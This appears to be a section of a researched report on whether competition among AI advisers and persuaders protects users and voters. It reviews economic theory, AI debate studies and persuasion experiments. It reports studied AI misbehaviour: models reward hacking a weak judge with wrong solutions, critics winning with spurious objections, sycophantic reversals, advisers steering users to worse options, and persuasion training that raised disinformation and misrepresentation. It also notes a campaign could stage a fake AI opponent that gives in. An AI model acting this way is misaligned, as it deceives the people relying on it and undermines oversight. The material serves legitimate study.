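The researchers tested moral judgements on 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of short moral cases. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to judge each action like an ordinary person, stood in for the user. Another model reworded this prompt 100 times to create 100 imperfect advisers. The best weighted average of their answers had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single adviser. For films, the researchers compared 100 such advisers with the average human ratings in MovieLens, a film-rating dataset, and the best weighted average had an error about 71% lower. The typical distance from the right answer,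 which is the square root of the mean squared error, fell by roughly 31% for moral judgements and 46% for films.

A simple average did much worse, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to cancel out biases by averaging chatbots' answers. It matters less for the theory, in which competition makes the advisers more informative and nobody has to calculate the weights.

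The ETHICS test was easy because the advisers were rewordings of the user's own prompt, so the researchers repeated both tests with advisers based on six distinct outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a lawyer or a fan of action films. They found similar results. For opinion polls, they used OpinionQA, in which members of the public and nine language models answer the same survey questions. Weighted combinations of the models again came closer to individual people's answers than the best single model did, and the fit generally improved as the researchers added models.

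These tests measure average error, whereas *ε* is the largest error over all actions and states. A combination that fits well on average could still be badly wrong about the decision where advisers have the most to gain. The tests also did not involve companies with commercial interests.

The researchers simulated competition separately, with five or six advisers and a user who picks the best one. Each adviser first offered the rule that suited it best. The advisers the user hadn't picked then took turns looking for a rule that they and the user would both prefer to the current rule, until none of them could find one. The researchers also calculated the worst equilibrium for the user in each case.

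The user's utility was never below the theoretical guarantee and was usually above it. In most cases, adding a second adviser made a substantial difference. But competition could help little in the simulation based on real film ratings. If all six genres are equally common, an adviser that always recommends its own favourites lowers the user's average utility by less than 0.01, when the best possible average is 0.85. The evidence that competition can correct serious bias therefore comes from utilities that the researchers made up.

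### Many users and personalised advisers

A real company has many customers who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the version in which users pick one adviser to cover this. It compares companies that can give each user a different conversation rule with companies that have to offer everyone the same one, as happens with a model that anybody can download.

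If companies can personalise, a weak condition is enough to protect users. Each company's utility must be a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a fully aligned adviser that knew what the companies all know. The earlier argument applies to each user separately, because a company can improve its offer to one user without changing what it tells anyone else. Only some of the companies have to meet the condition, and others can enter the market without weakening the guarantee.

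Without personalisation, the same condition can leave everyone uninformed. Suppose one of 100 equally likely treatments works, and two patients must each choose a treatment or go without. The right treatment is worth 1 to a patient, a wrong one 0, and going without 0.05. Company 1 gets 1/3 if patient 1 chooses the right treatment and 2/3 if patient 2 goes without. Company 2's payoffs are the same with the patients swapped. If both companies stay silent, both patients go without and each company gets 2/3. If company 1 revealed the answer, both patients would hear it and company 1 would get only 1/3. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each patient gets 0.05 instead of 1. If each company could speak to one patient alone, company 1 would tell patient 1 the answer and company 2 would tell patient 2.

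A stronger condition protects users even when everyone gets the same adviser. Each company's utility must be a weighted sum of the users' utilities, so a company may favour some users but can't want any of them to do badly. The companies must also be able to reveal everything they know, or at least lose little by spending one round asking who the user is. This protection can fail if a company gains even one customer it wants to keep uninformed, because it may then withhold information from everyone. With personalised advisers, existing users keep their guarantee.

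The researchers tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. The error was about 30 to 40% larger under the strong condition. The strong guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that grows when no company gives much weight to a particular group. With a single model, this factor ranged from about 7 to over 10,000 for the worst-served political group. Adding one or two models reduced it greatly. But even at 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee would offer very little protection.

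Burtell and Woodside saw personal data as a source of power over users, whereas here personalisation protects them. The difference comes from assuming that each user knows how every company's adviser will treat her. That is harder to know when an adviser is personalised, because public tests and other people's experience don't show what it would say to her.

### How much one biased adviser reveals

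The benefit of competition depends on how well a user does without it. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied a user with *n* yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of several products is worth buying. She wants to answer as many as possible correctly. Her only adviser knows all the answers but wants her to say yes as often as possible.

They prove that an adviser that does the best it can for itself closes at most half the gap between the user's score without advice and a perfect score. Without advice, she can expect at least half her answers to be right, so the adviser can raise her score by at most 50%. If the answers are independent, the adviser doesn't raise her score at all. The prosecutor's investigation, which didn't make the judge right more often, is an example with a single question.

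The proof relies on a trade-off between yes answers and correct ones. If we count one point when the user is right and another when she says yes, each question can total at most 2 points if the true answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The more often the adviser gets her to say yes, the lower the limit on her number of correct answers. The adviser can always get a fairly large number of yeses by showing her the true list of answers and a randomly drawn list without telling her which is which. Where the lists differ, she thinks yes and no are equally likely, and by assumption she then says yes.

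The user can benefit when the answers to her questions are related, because a message that persuades her to say yes to one question may reveal information about another. In an example with six questions, her expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, still well below the 6 she could reach if competition led to full disclosure. Yachbes and Tardos leave the case of several advisers to future work.

### Would these guarantees hold in practice?

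Most people don't compare AI advisers carefully. Collina and colleagues partly address this problem with the version in which a user or her employer compares the advisers once and then keeps the winner. They also concede that they assume the user makes the best possible use of every model and draws the right conclusions from its output, and they call for methods that don't depend on this assumption.

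The concession matters because people may not recognise the better adviser even if they compare. In the experiment with hidden instructions, most people with a financial problem called their adviser helpful even though it was steering them to a worse option. The proofs hold only if an honest adviser wins the user over. If users choose by impression, a company may do better with an adviser that only seems honest. El and Zou (2025) warn in *Moloch's Bargain* that market pressure can erode alignment. Comparison also mainly protects the people who do it, since a doctor who consults only company A's adviser doesn't hear what company B's adviser would have told her.

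Shared biases are a more basic problem because careful comparison can't solve them. Collina and colleagues argue that the condition gets easier to meet as more varied models become available. They also prove that if every developer aims for the user's utility and misses at random, the average of enough models will be close to it. But by their formula, with ten actions and ten states, a 95% chance that *ε* is at most 0.1 would take 415 independent models, far more than there are major developers. A well-chosen weighted average could need fewer models than a simple one. If developers all miss in the same direction, because they use similar training data or all profit from engagement, averaging more models doesn't remove the shared error. Collina and colleagues leave open how to audit a market for this condition and which regulations or incentives would help maintain it.

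Shared ignorance causes a similar problem. The guarantees compare the user with someone who has all the advisers' information. If every model has learned the same false claim about a drug, the guarantees can hold and the user can still choose the wrong treatment.

Companies can also change a model after people start using it. Collina and colleagues defend the assumption of commitment by arguing that training a model is expensive and its weights then stay fixed. They accept that cheap-talk models, in which nobody commits, may fit better as AI agents become more changeable. But a company can already alter a chatbot's instructions without retraining it. It could offer a hospital an honest adviser during the trial and a biased one after the hospital signs the contract. The hospital could keep testing the adviser and reserve the right to leave, but this would work only if the company couldn't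 tell the tests from ordinary use.

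## Do opposing arguments cancel out? The experimental evidence

The theory of competing persuaders mostly assumes a target who correctly weighs everything she hears. Real people may respond to two opposing persuaders in other ways. The persuaders' effects may cancel, leaving people where they started. The more persuasive side may win, whether or not it is right. Or people may compare the two cases and judge better than they would have alone.

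### How to tell these outcomes apart

Comparing people who heard both sides with people who heard neither isn't enough to show how the arguments affected them. If average opinion is the same in both groups, the arguments may have moved nobody or moved equal numbers of people each way. If it differs, the cause may be one persuader's skill or the better evidence on that side.

To separate skill from truth, researchers would need a question with a known answer, two persuaders of unequal skill, and a coin toss to decide which of them argues for the right answer. The table gives the shift towards the right answer that each outcome predicts, compared with a control group. (The numbers are invented.)

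| Outcome | Stronger persuader argues for the right answer | Stronger persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The effects cancel | 0 | 0 |
| The stronger side wins | +5 | −5 |
| The target judges better | +5 | +5 |

Real results would probably be a mixture. For example, shifts of +7 and +1 would mean that being right was worth 4 points and being more skilful was worth 3.

Experiments so far have tested the advantage of being right and the advantage of being skilled separately, but not together. Most studies of AI debate use the same model for both sides, so they test the advantage of being right. A study of legal arguments varies the advocates' skill, but its questions have no agreed answer.

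### What simple addition predicts

In the British experiments on attitudes, AI persuaders moved people 12.9 points on average, and elite debaters moved them 8.3. If a person talks to an AI on one side and a debater on the other, and the effects simply add up, she will end up 4.6 points closer to the AI's position than she started. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects add up, because they matched each participant with only one persuader.

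The true figure could be higher or lower. The debater might expose the AI's weakest claims, which would reduce the AI's effect. Or a person who has just read dozens of claims might pay little attention to the debater.

Timing would matter even if opposing effects simply added together. Suppose a third of each effect remains after a month, roughly as in the US election experiment. If the AI goes first and the debater follows a month later, the AI's 12.9 points will have shrunk to 4.3, so the debater's side will lead by 4.0 points after the second conversation, even though the debater is less persuasive. In the opposite order, the AI's side will lead by 10.1 points.

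### Competing messages before chatbots

Political scientists studied rival messages long before capable chatbots existed. Many of their experiments used frames, which present an issue in terms of one consideration. For example, a message about limiting urban growth can focus on protecting green space or on the local economy.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) argued that the methods of earlier studies had exaggerated the power of framing. They tested adults and students with competing frames on two issues, urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the influence of the frames but did not eliminate it. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it.

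This looks more like the stronger side winning than the two sides cancelling out. However, a high-quality frame in this research is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is true. An AI could also still gain by writing more, because it usually adds new claims instead of repeating the same one.

Chong and Druckman then studied timing in two experiments. In the first, they asked 1,302 people about the Patriot Act, a US security law. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, earlier research had typically found that two competing messages can cancel each other out if people receive them together. When the messages arrived at different times, people tended to lose track of the earlier arguments and give more weight to the latest. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) cite several other studies with the same finding. In a news-framing experiment with 1,324 people, the latest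 message also had the strongest effect. Repeating a message did not reliably make it more effective, although repetition could help if the gap was short.

In most of these experiments, people had to read whatever the researchers gave them. Druckman and colleagues instead let participants choose what to read about health care policy, and found that the first frame dominated and people rejected later ones. For the bus campaigns, this means speaking last is an advantage only if the voter still opens that campaign's texts, and she may not once she has taken the other side.

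### When people judge a debate between AIs

AI safety researchers study opposing arguments for a different purpose, which is to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed doing this through debate. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. The judge's decisions can then serve as a reward in training. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the honest side should have an advantage even when the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.

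Studies usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is right about half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results up to 2024, which were mixed. Short debates about a reading passage did not make judges more accurate. Debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

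Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so some of the benefit may come from debaters finding evidence rather than helping the judge weigh it. This fits the economic theory, in which rivals help most when they have evidence to reveal.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the participant could question either of them. In others, a single copy argued for an assigned side. All the AIs had reference sources to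 cite.

| Participants | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead in final accuracy over a single adviser could be due to chance.

The published figures also show that the overall improvement came from people who started with the right answer. They abandoned it 31% of the time after hearing one AI adviser, but only 15% of the time after hearing two AIs debate. People who started with a wrong answer corrected it about 45% of the time in both cases. This suggests that the opposing arguments did not simply cancel out, because then corrections should have become rarer too.

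This is good evidence that people can judge better after hearing both sides, though it comes from only 68 people, most of whom judged many claims. Debate also left them overconfident. On a standard measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, where lower is better, they scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25.

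The newest study, by Carro and colleagues, covered ten less familiar subjects, all scientific or technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. It recruited 507 people across five experiments. About half the participants in each experiment began with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

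Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and went from 51% to 49% after a session with a single adviser. The debate group's improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The groups were also small, with about 90 and 80 people judging by the percentages, so chance could easily produce a nine-point gap in final accuracy.

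Carro and colleagues also pooled participants' judgements into votes by small groups. When confident participants' votes counted for more, groups decided correctly 46% of the time before the debate and 65% after it. In a separate experiment, groups discussed the debate after reading it, but the discussion did not improve their accuracy. An election also combines many separate judgements, so a small improvement in each voter's accuracy could greatly affect the result, provided that the voters don't all make the same mistake.

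### When the judge is another AI

The evidence is less encouraging when an AI, such as the voter's defensive agent, judges the arguments. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

Some AI judges also became more entrenched. The researchers told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each subject. In panels of three, reading a debate raised accuracy from 91% to 97% among copies with the true belief and lowered it from 11% to 4% among those with the false belief. The same arguments pushed the two groups further apart, an outcome distinct from cancellation, victory for the stronger side or better judgement. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false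 belief rose from 4% to 20%. The models were also told what to believe, so their behaviour may be weak evidence of how people with real convictions respond.

When the Claude judges then discussed the case, those who were right but outnumbered gave in to the majority 26% of the time, while those who were wrong and outnumbered did so 18% of the time. In panels that mixed several companies' models, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were wrong than when they were right. This difference was clear in panels of seven but could be due to chance in panels of three.

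Elasky and colleagues examined when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once the critic had spoken, taking its disagreement as evidence instead of testing it. Rebuttals made no difference in any pairing, so most of the benefit came from a single independent objection. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.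 The critic could also admit that the solution was correct, which a rival campaign's agent would rarely do.

Debate can also fail because the debaters learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers added a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers, which would not be available for most real questions, gave 77.3%.

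This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's messages. In early tests without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain. A word limit also removed the AI's lead over the debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Rules on length can therefore affect whether the honest side wins. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment in which critics learned to win with spurious objections even as the main model's answers became more accurate.

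### A strong advocate against a weak one

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and the experiments by Carro and colleagues used the same model on both sides, so neither could measure how often a stronger persuader beats a weaker one. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this for AI judges in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 cases in which appeal court judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed, and had four models write arguments of up to 300 words for each side. They then gave 20 AI judges the facts of a case and two opposing arguments by different models. Some of the judges were the same model with different settings.

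Each advocate argued for either side at random, so if judges decided purely on the case, every advocate would win about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate won 58 to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge, so the opposing arguments did not cancel out. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. But because the cases have no agreed answer, the study can't show whether the stronger advocate led judges to better decisions.

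The order of the arguments also mattered. When the researchers reversed it in the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates, the most consistent judges changed their verdict in 11% of those trials and the least consistent in 58%. Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured either the first or the second party.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least consistent judge, and its other results show why apparent cancellation can be misleading. Of all the judges, it was the least affected by which advocate argued for which side, but its decisions weren't firm. When the researchers showed it a single argument against its initial decision, it reversed that decision 82% of the time, compared with less than 20% for GPT-5.1, a larger model. Suttle and Lillis conclude that small models like GPT-5-nano probably can't tell which of two opposing arguments is stronger, so their decisions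 are partly random.

The same could be true of people. If a voter hears both bus campaigns and doesn't change her mind, she may have weighed the arguments and found them equally good, or been unable to compare them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by presenting the arguments in both orders to different people and varying how good each argument is.

Hearing two opposing advocates did remove one weakness, because the model then had no single user to agree with. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger allowance for reasoning, changed its decision in 11% of trials when it saw only an opposing argument. When the researchers also showed the model its earlier decision and presented the argument as a user's reply, it did so in 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user.

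Deciding which argument ought to win is also hard. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100 cases, little better than chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them last.

### Why a voter is not a judge

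Judges in a debate know that two sides are competing and that each will leave out whatever hurts its case. They see both arguments together, the debaters can answer each other, and the rules give both sides similar amounts of space. In the experiments on human judges, the judges also knew that one of the two answers was right.

The bus voter has none of these guarantees. The Yes agent may text her on Monday and the No agent two weeks later. The No agent can't rebut what the Yes agent said unless the voter repeats it, and by then she may have forgotten the details. Neither agent has a word limit. Both may make false claims, so rejecting one agent's claim doesn't show that the other's is true. Nobody has asked her to find the right answer, so she may stop reading.

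A voter may also never hear the second side. Suppose each campaign texts the same 100,000 voters and gets replies from 1.7% of them, as in the West Virginia campaign. If the replies are independent, only about 29 people will talk to both agents, while more than 3,300 will talk to just one. The real overlap would probably be larger, because people who enjoy discussing politics may answer both. But most people who talked to an agent would still hear from only one, and the experiments found no gain in accuracy for people with a single adviser.

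No published experiment appears to have had people talk separately to two AI persuaders on opposite sides of an issue and then measured their attitudes. The study by Rahman and colleagues comes close, because participants could question two opposing AIs, but their task was to judge a debate. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 83 people each talked to one chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or stayed balanced, then discussed the issue with another person. Those who talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more, even though they trusted it less.

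*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) studied conformity by putting two AI agents into the same conversation with a person. One agent encouraged the person to do something, and the other had instructions to counter the first agent's arguments. The study had 480 participants in Japan, divided equally among four conditions. Its main claim is that people tend to follow when the second agent is persuaded by the first. A campaign could exploit this by running both agents and having the supposed opponent give in.

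## What competition for an audience rewards

Whether rival arguments inform people also depends on what the arguments contain. A persuader competing with another will put its money and training into whatever wins the audience over, whether or not it is accurate information. Economic models of contests show how strong this pressure can become, and experiments with language models suggest where it leads.

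### Persuasion as a contest

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals spend resources that they can't get back, whether they win or lose. In 1980, Gordon Tullock proposed a simple formula for a contest between two people who want the same political favour, and economists have since applied it to lawsuits, advertising and election campaigns. If the two sides spend *x*₁ and *x*₂, side 1 wins with probability

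*p*₁ = *x*₁ʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ).

Suppose that winning is worth *V* to each side. Side 1 then expects to gain *p*₁*V* − *x*₁. It should keep spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when

*rV* *x*₁ʳ⁻¹ *x*₂ʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ)² = 1.

If both sides spend the same amount *x*, the left side simplifies to *rV*/(4*x*), so *x* = *rV*/4.

Suppose *r* is 1 and the bus measure is worth $1 million to each campaign. Each campaign spends $250,000, so together they spend half the prize, and each wins half the time. They would also each win half the time if both spent $1,000, but spending would not stay that low, because either campaign could raise its chance of winning to 97% by spending about $31,000 instead.

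Only the ratio of the two efforts matters in this formula. If AI makes persuasion ten times cheaper for both campaigns, each still spends $250,000, and voters get ten times as many messages.

The number *r* measures how decisive a small advantage in spending is. A campaign that spends 10% more than its rival wins 52% of the time if *r* is 1, 55% if *r* is 2 and 72% if *r* is 10. As *r* grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the higher spender always wins and both sides pay.

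The solution *rV*/4 works only up to *r* = 2, where the two sides together spend the whole prize. Above that, each would lose money on average and would do better to spend nothing. But if one side spends nothing, the other can win with a tiny amount, and then the first side would want to compete again. So no equilibrium exists in which both sides spend the same fixed amount. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that an equilibrium does exist in which both sides choose their spending at random, with the same probabilities. Neither side can gain by changing its probabilities, but spending varies from one contest to the next. On average, the two sides together spend no more than the prize.

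Baye and colleagues compare this with a laboratory experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which pairs of people competed for $8. With *r* = 1, the formula predicts spending of $2 each, and people spent $2.24 on average. With *r* = 3, the formula would give an impossible $6 each. People spent $3.34 on average, so together a pair spent 84% of the prize.

A small spending advantage can affect the result of an election far more than it affects any one vote. Suppose *r* is 1 for each of 10,001 voters, who all decide independently, and the Yes campaign spends 4% more than the No campaign. The Yes campaign then has a 51% chance of winning each voter, but an over 97% chance of winning the majority. Real elections are much less predictable, because voters react to the same news and campaigns don't know exactly where opinion stands. Still, a winner-takes-all vote gives campaigns a strong reason to pay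 for small advantages.

### What truth is worth in a contest

Tullock's formula was originally an assumption about how spending affects the result. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive it from the way an audience might reason. In their main example, both parties to a court case spend money to produce evidence, and the more a party spends, the stronger its evidence. The court compares the strength of the two sides' evidence and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It takes the evidence at face value, without considering how much each party spent or what either might have left out.

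In the simplest version, where strength is proportional to spending, the odds that a side wins are the odds the audience gave it beforehand, multiplied by the advantage it gets from being right and by the ratio of its spending to its rival's. Suppose a voter starts undecided, and a dollar buys twice as much evidence for the true side as for the false one. If the campaigns spend equally, the true side wins 67% of the time. If the false side spends twice as much, each side wins half the time, and if it spends four times as much, the false side wins 67% of the time.

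Truth therefore makes persuasion cheaper, but a rich enough rival can overcome that advantage. In the theory of disclosure, by contrast, one conclusive document can settle the matter however much the other side spends. Skaperdas and Vaidya reach a different result because they assume the audience doesn't ask why it is seeing a particular piece of evidence. They consider this a reasonable approximation for many voters and consumers.

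They also consider an audience that picks whichever side seems likely enough to be right. If the rivals know exactly how such an audience leans, the contest becomes a kind of all-pay auction, because each side knows how much stronger its evidence has to be. If the rivals are unsure how the audience leans, the smoother formula can apply again. Personal data could therefore intensify the competition for a voter even if it hardly makes the messages more persuasive. The experiments on tailored messages did not test this.

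Exactly how much rivals spend depends on how their efforts determine the chance of winning. *Difference‐Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2016) studies contests in which that chance depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of the ratio. In these contests, rivals spend only part of the prize's value.

It is also unclear whether AI agents that controlled their own budgets would spend like the rivals in these models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, found no such comparison for Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that in two other games, agents tended to cooperate instead of settling at the equilibrium, provided they played several rounds and both could benefit.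 Two campaigns' agents might similarly learn to spend less. That would save the campaigns money, but they might also look less hard for each other's mistakes.

### When one side has the better model

Now suppose that *r* is 1 but side 1 has a better AI, so that each dollar it spends counts three times as much. Its chance of winning is 3*x*₁ / (3*x*₁ + *x*₂). Each side again spends until another dollar is worth exactly one dollar, which gives

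3*x*₂*V* / (3*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1 for side 1, and 3*x*₁*V* / (3*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1 for side 2.

Both can hold only if *x*₁ = *x*₂. Each side therefore spends 3*V*/16, and the stronger side wins 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the time. With a prize of $1 million, the results are:

| Campaign | Spending | Chance of winning | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal campaigns | $250,000 | 50% | $250,000 |
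| The stronger of two unequal campaigns | $187,500 | 75% | $562,500 |
| The weaker of two unequal campaigns | $187,500 | 25% | $62,500 |

Inequality reduces total spending, but the stronger side gets most of the benefit, whether or not it is right.

With these numbers, campaigns would also race to get the best model. Suppose two campaigns start out equal and a company offers both of them a better model. A campaign gains $312,500 by buying it if its rival doesn't, and $187,500 if its rival does, so both will buy it at any price below $187,500. In this equilibrium, they have the same chances as before but have each paid for the model, so only the AI company gains.

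The company might earn even more by selling to only one campaign. If it auctioned exclusive access, each campaign would bid up to $500,000, which is how much more it would gain from being the stronger side than the weaker one. Selling to both at a single price would earn the company at most $375,000. An AI company that cared only about revenue would therefore prefer an unequal contest.

A threefold advantage is probably too large to assume when both campaigns can buy a leading model. In the November 2025 experiments on US policy issues, the most persuasive chatbot had about 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive. With that ratio as the multiplier, the better-equipped side would win 61% of the time. Cheap extra training can also make a small open model much more persuasive, which narrows the gap further.

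Contest organisers often handicap the stronger side, as when favourites in horse racing carry extra weight (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020, *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests*). A limit on message length might similarly handicap AI persuaders, since such a limit eliminated the AI's lead over skilled debaters. But it would also restrict an AI whose longer messages were accurate.

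### Models trained to win an audience

In these formulas, "effort" can be anything that moves the audience. Suppose invented statistics cost half as much as real ones and nobody can tell them apart. A side that invents its statistics then gets twice as many for the same money, and an honest rival wins only a third of the time.

El and Zou tested whether training can push AI models in this direction even when nobody asks for deception. They called the result "Moloch's Bargain", after an essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. They always instructed the models to stay faithful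 to the source.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote some thoughts about them, then chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote competing messages from the same source, and the researchers trained it to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. The second method, text feedback, did the same but also trained the model to predict what each character in the audience had thought of the messages. These comments may show which parts of the winning message worked, which the audience's choice alone does not show.

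The researchers then had each trained model compete with its original version and used GPT-4o to look for misbehaviour in the models' messages. In the table, the first number in each pair is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the time.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
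|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 26.7% | 30.0% / 29.9% |
| | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 23.0% | 24.5% / 25.0% |
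| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.6% | 1.7% / 1.9% |
| | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 1.0% | 1.2% / 1.4% |

Misbehaviour became more common in nine of the ten rows. For example, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. The exception is Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and less inaccurate, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

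The best-known figures from this work make the trade-off look steeper than it was. El and Zou's abstract for ICML 2026 reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures come from Qwen with text feedback, but disinformation rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, or about three more posts in every hundred. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, less than the variation between repeated rounds of scoring. For elections, the abstract pairs a gain in votes from Llama with increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen.

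### How far to trust the simulation

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more often, but their misbehaviour increased much less consistently. Populist language rose by 14 to 25% in relative terms, and misrepresentation by 6 to 47%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Disinformation in social media posts rose by 77% in one case and fell in the other three. The rise in populist language is therefore the most reliable result, but populist language is also the least clearly dishonest of these behaviours.

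The automatic scoring has problems too. GPT-4o flagged numbers and other quantitative claims as disinformation if they were not in the source. This counts true figures from outside the source as disinformation and misses any lie that makes no quantitative claim. For populism, GPT-4o flagged charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which a candidate can use without deceiving anyone.

El and Zou had people check 100 of the messages, 20 for each kind of misbehaviour. The scorer's labels usually matched the human judgments, except that it missed four of ten cases of unsafe encouragement. But ten harmless messages for each kind of misbehaviour are too few to reveal a small rate of false alarms. If the scorer wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages, it would have an 82% chance of making no mistakes on ten of them. That 2% is more than the share of Qwen's social media posts that the scorer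 flagged before training. A constant rate of false alarms can't produce an increase by itself, but a change in writing style could, if it caused the scorer to wrongly flag more messages.

The simulated audience is a bigger limitation. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 characters, so if it favors messages with specific numbers, all 20 probably will. The characters also saw only the two messages and had no source to check them against. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the effect. In experiments with real people, choosing replies for their persuasiveness also made an AI slightly less accurate. This gives some support to the general result, but the experiments don't show increases like these.

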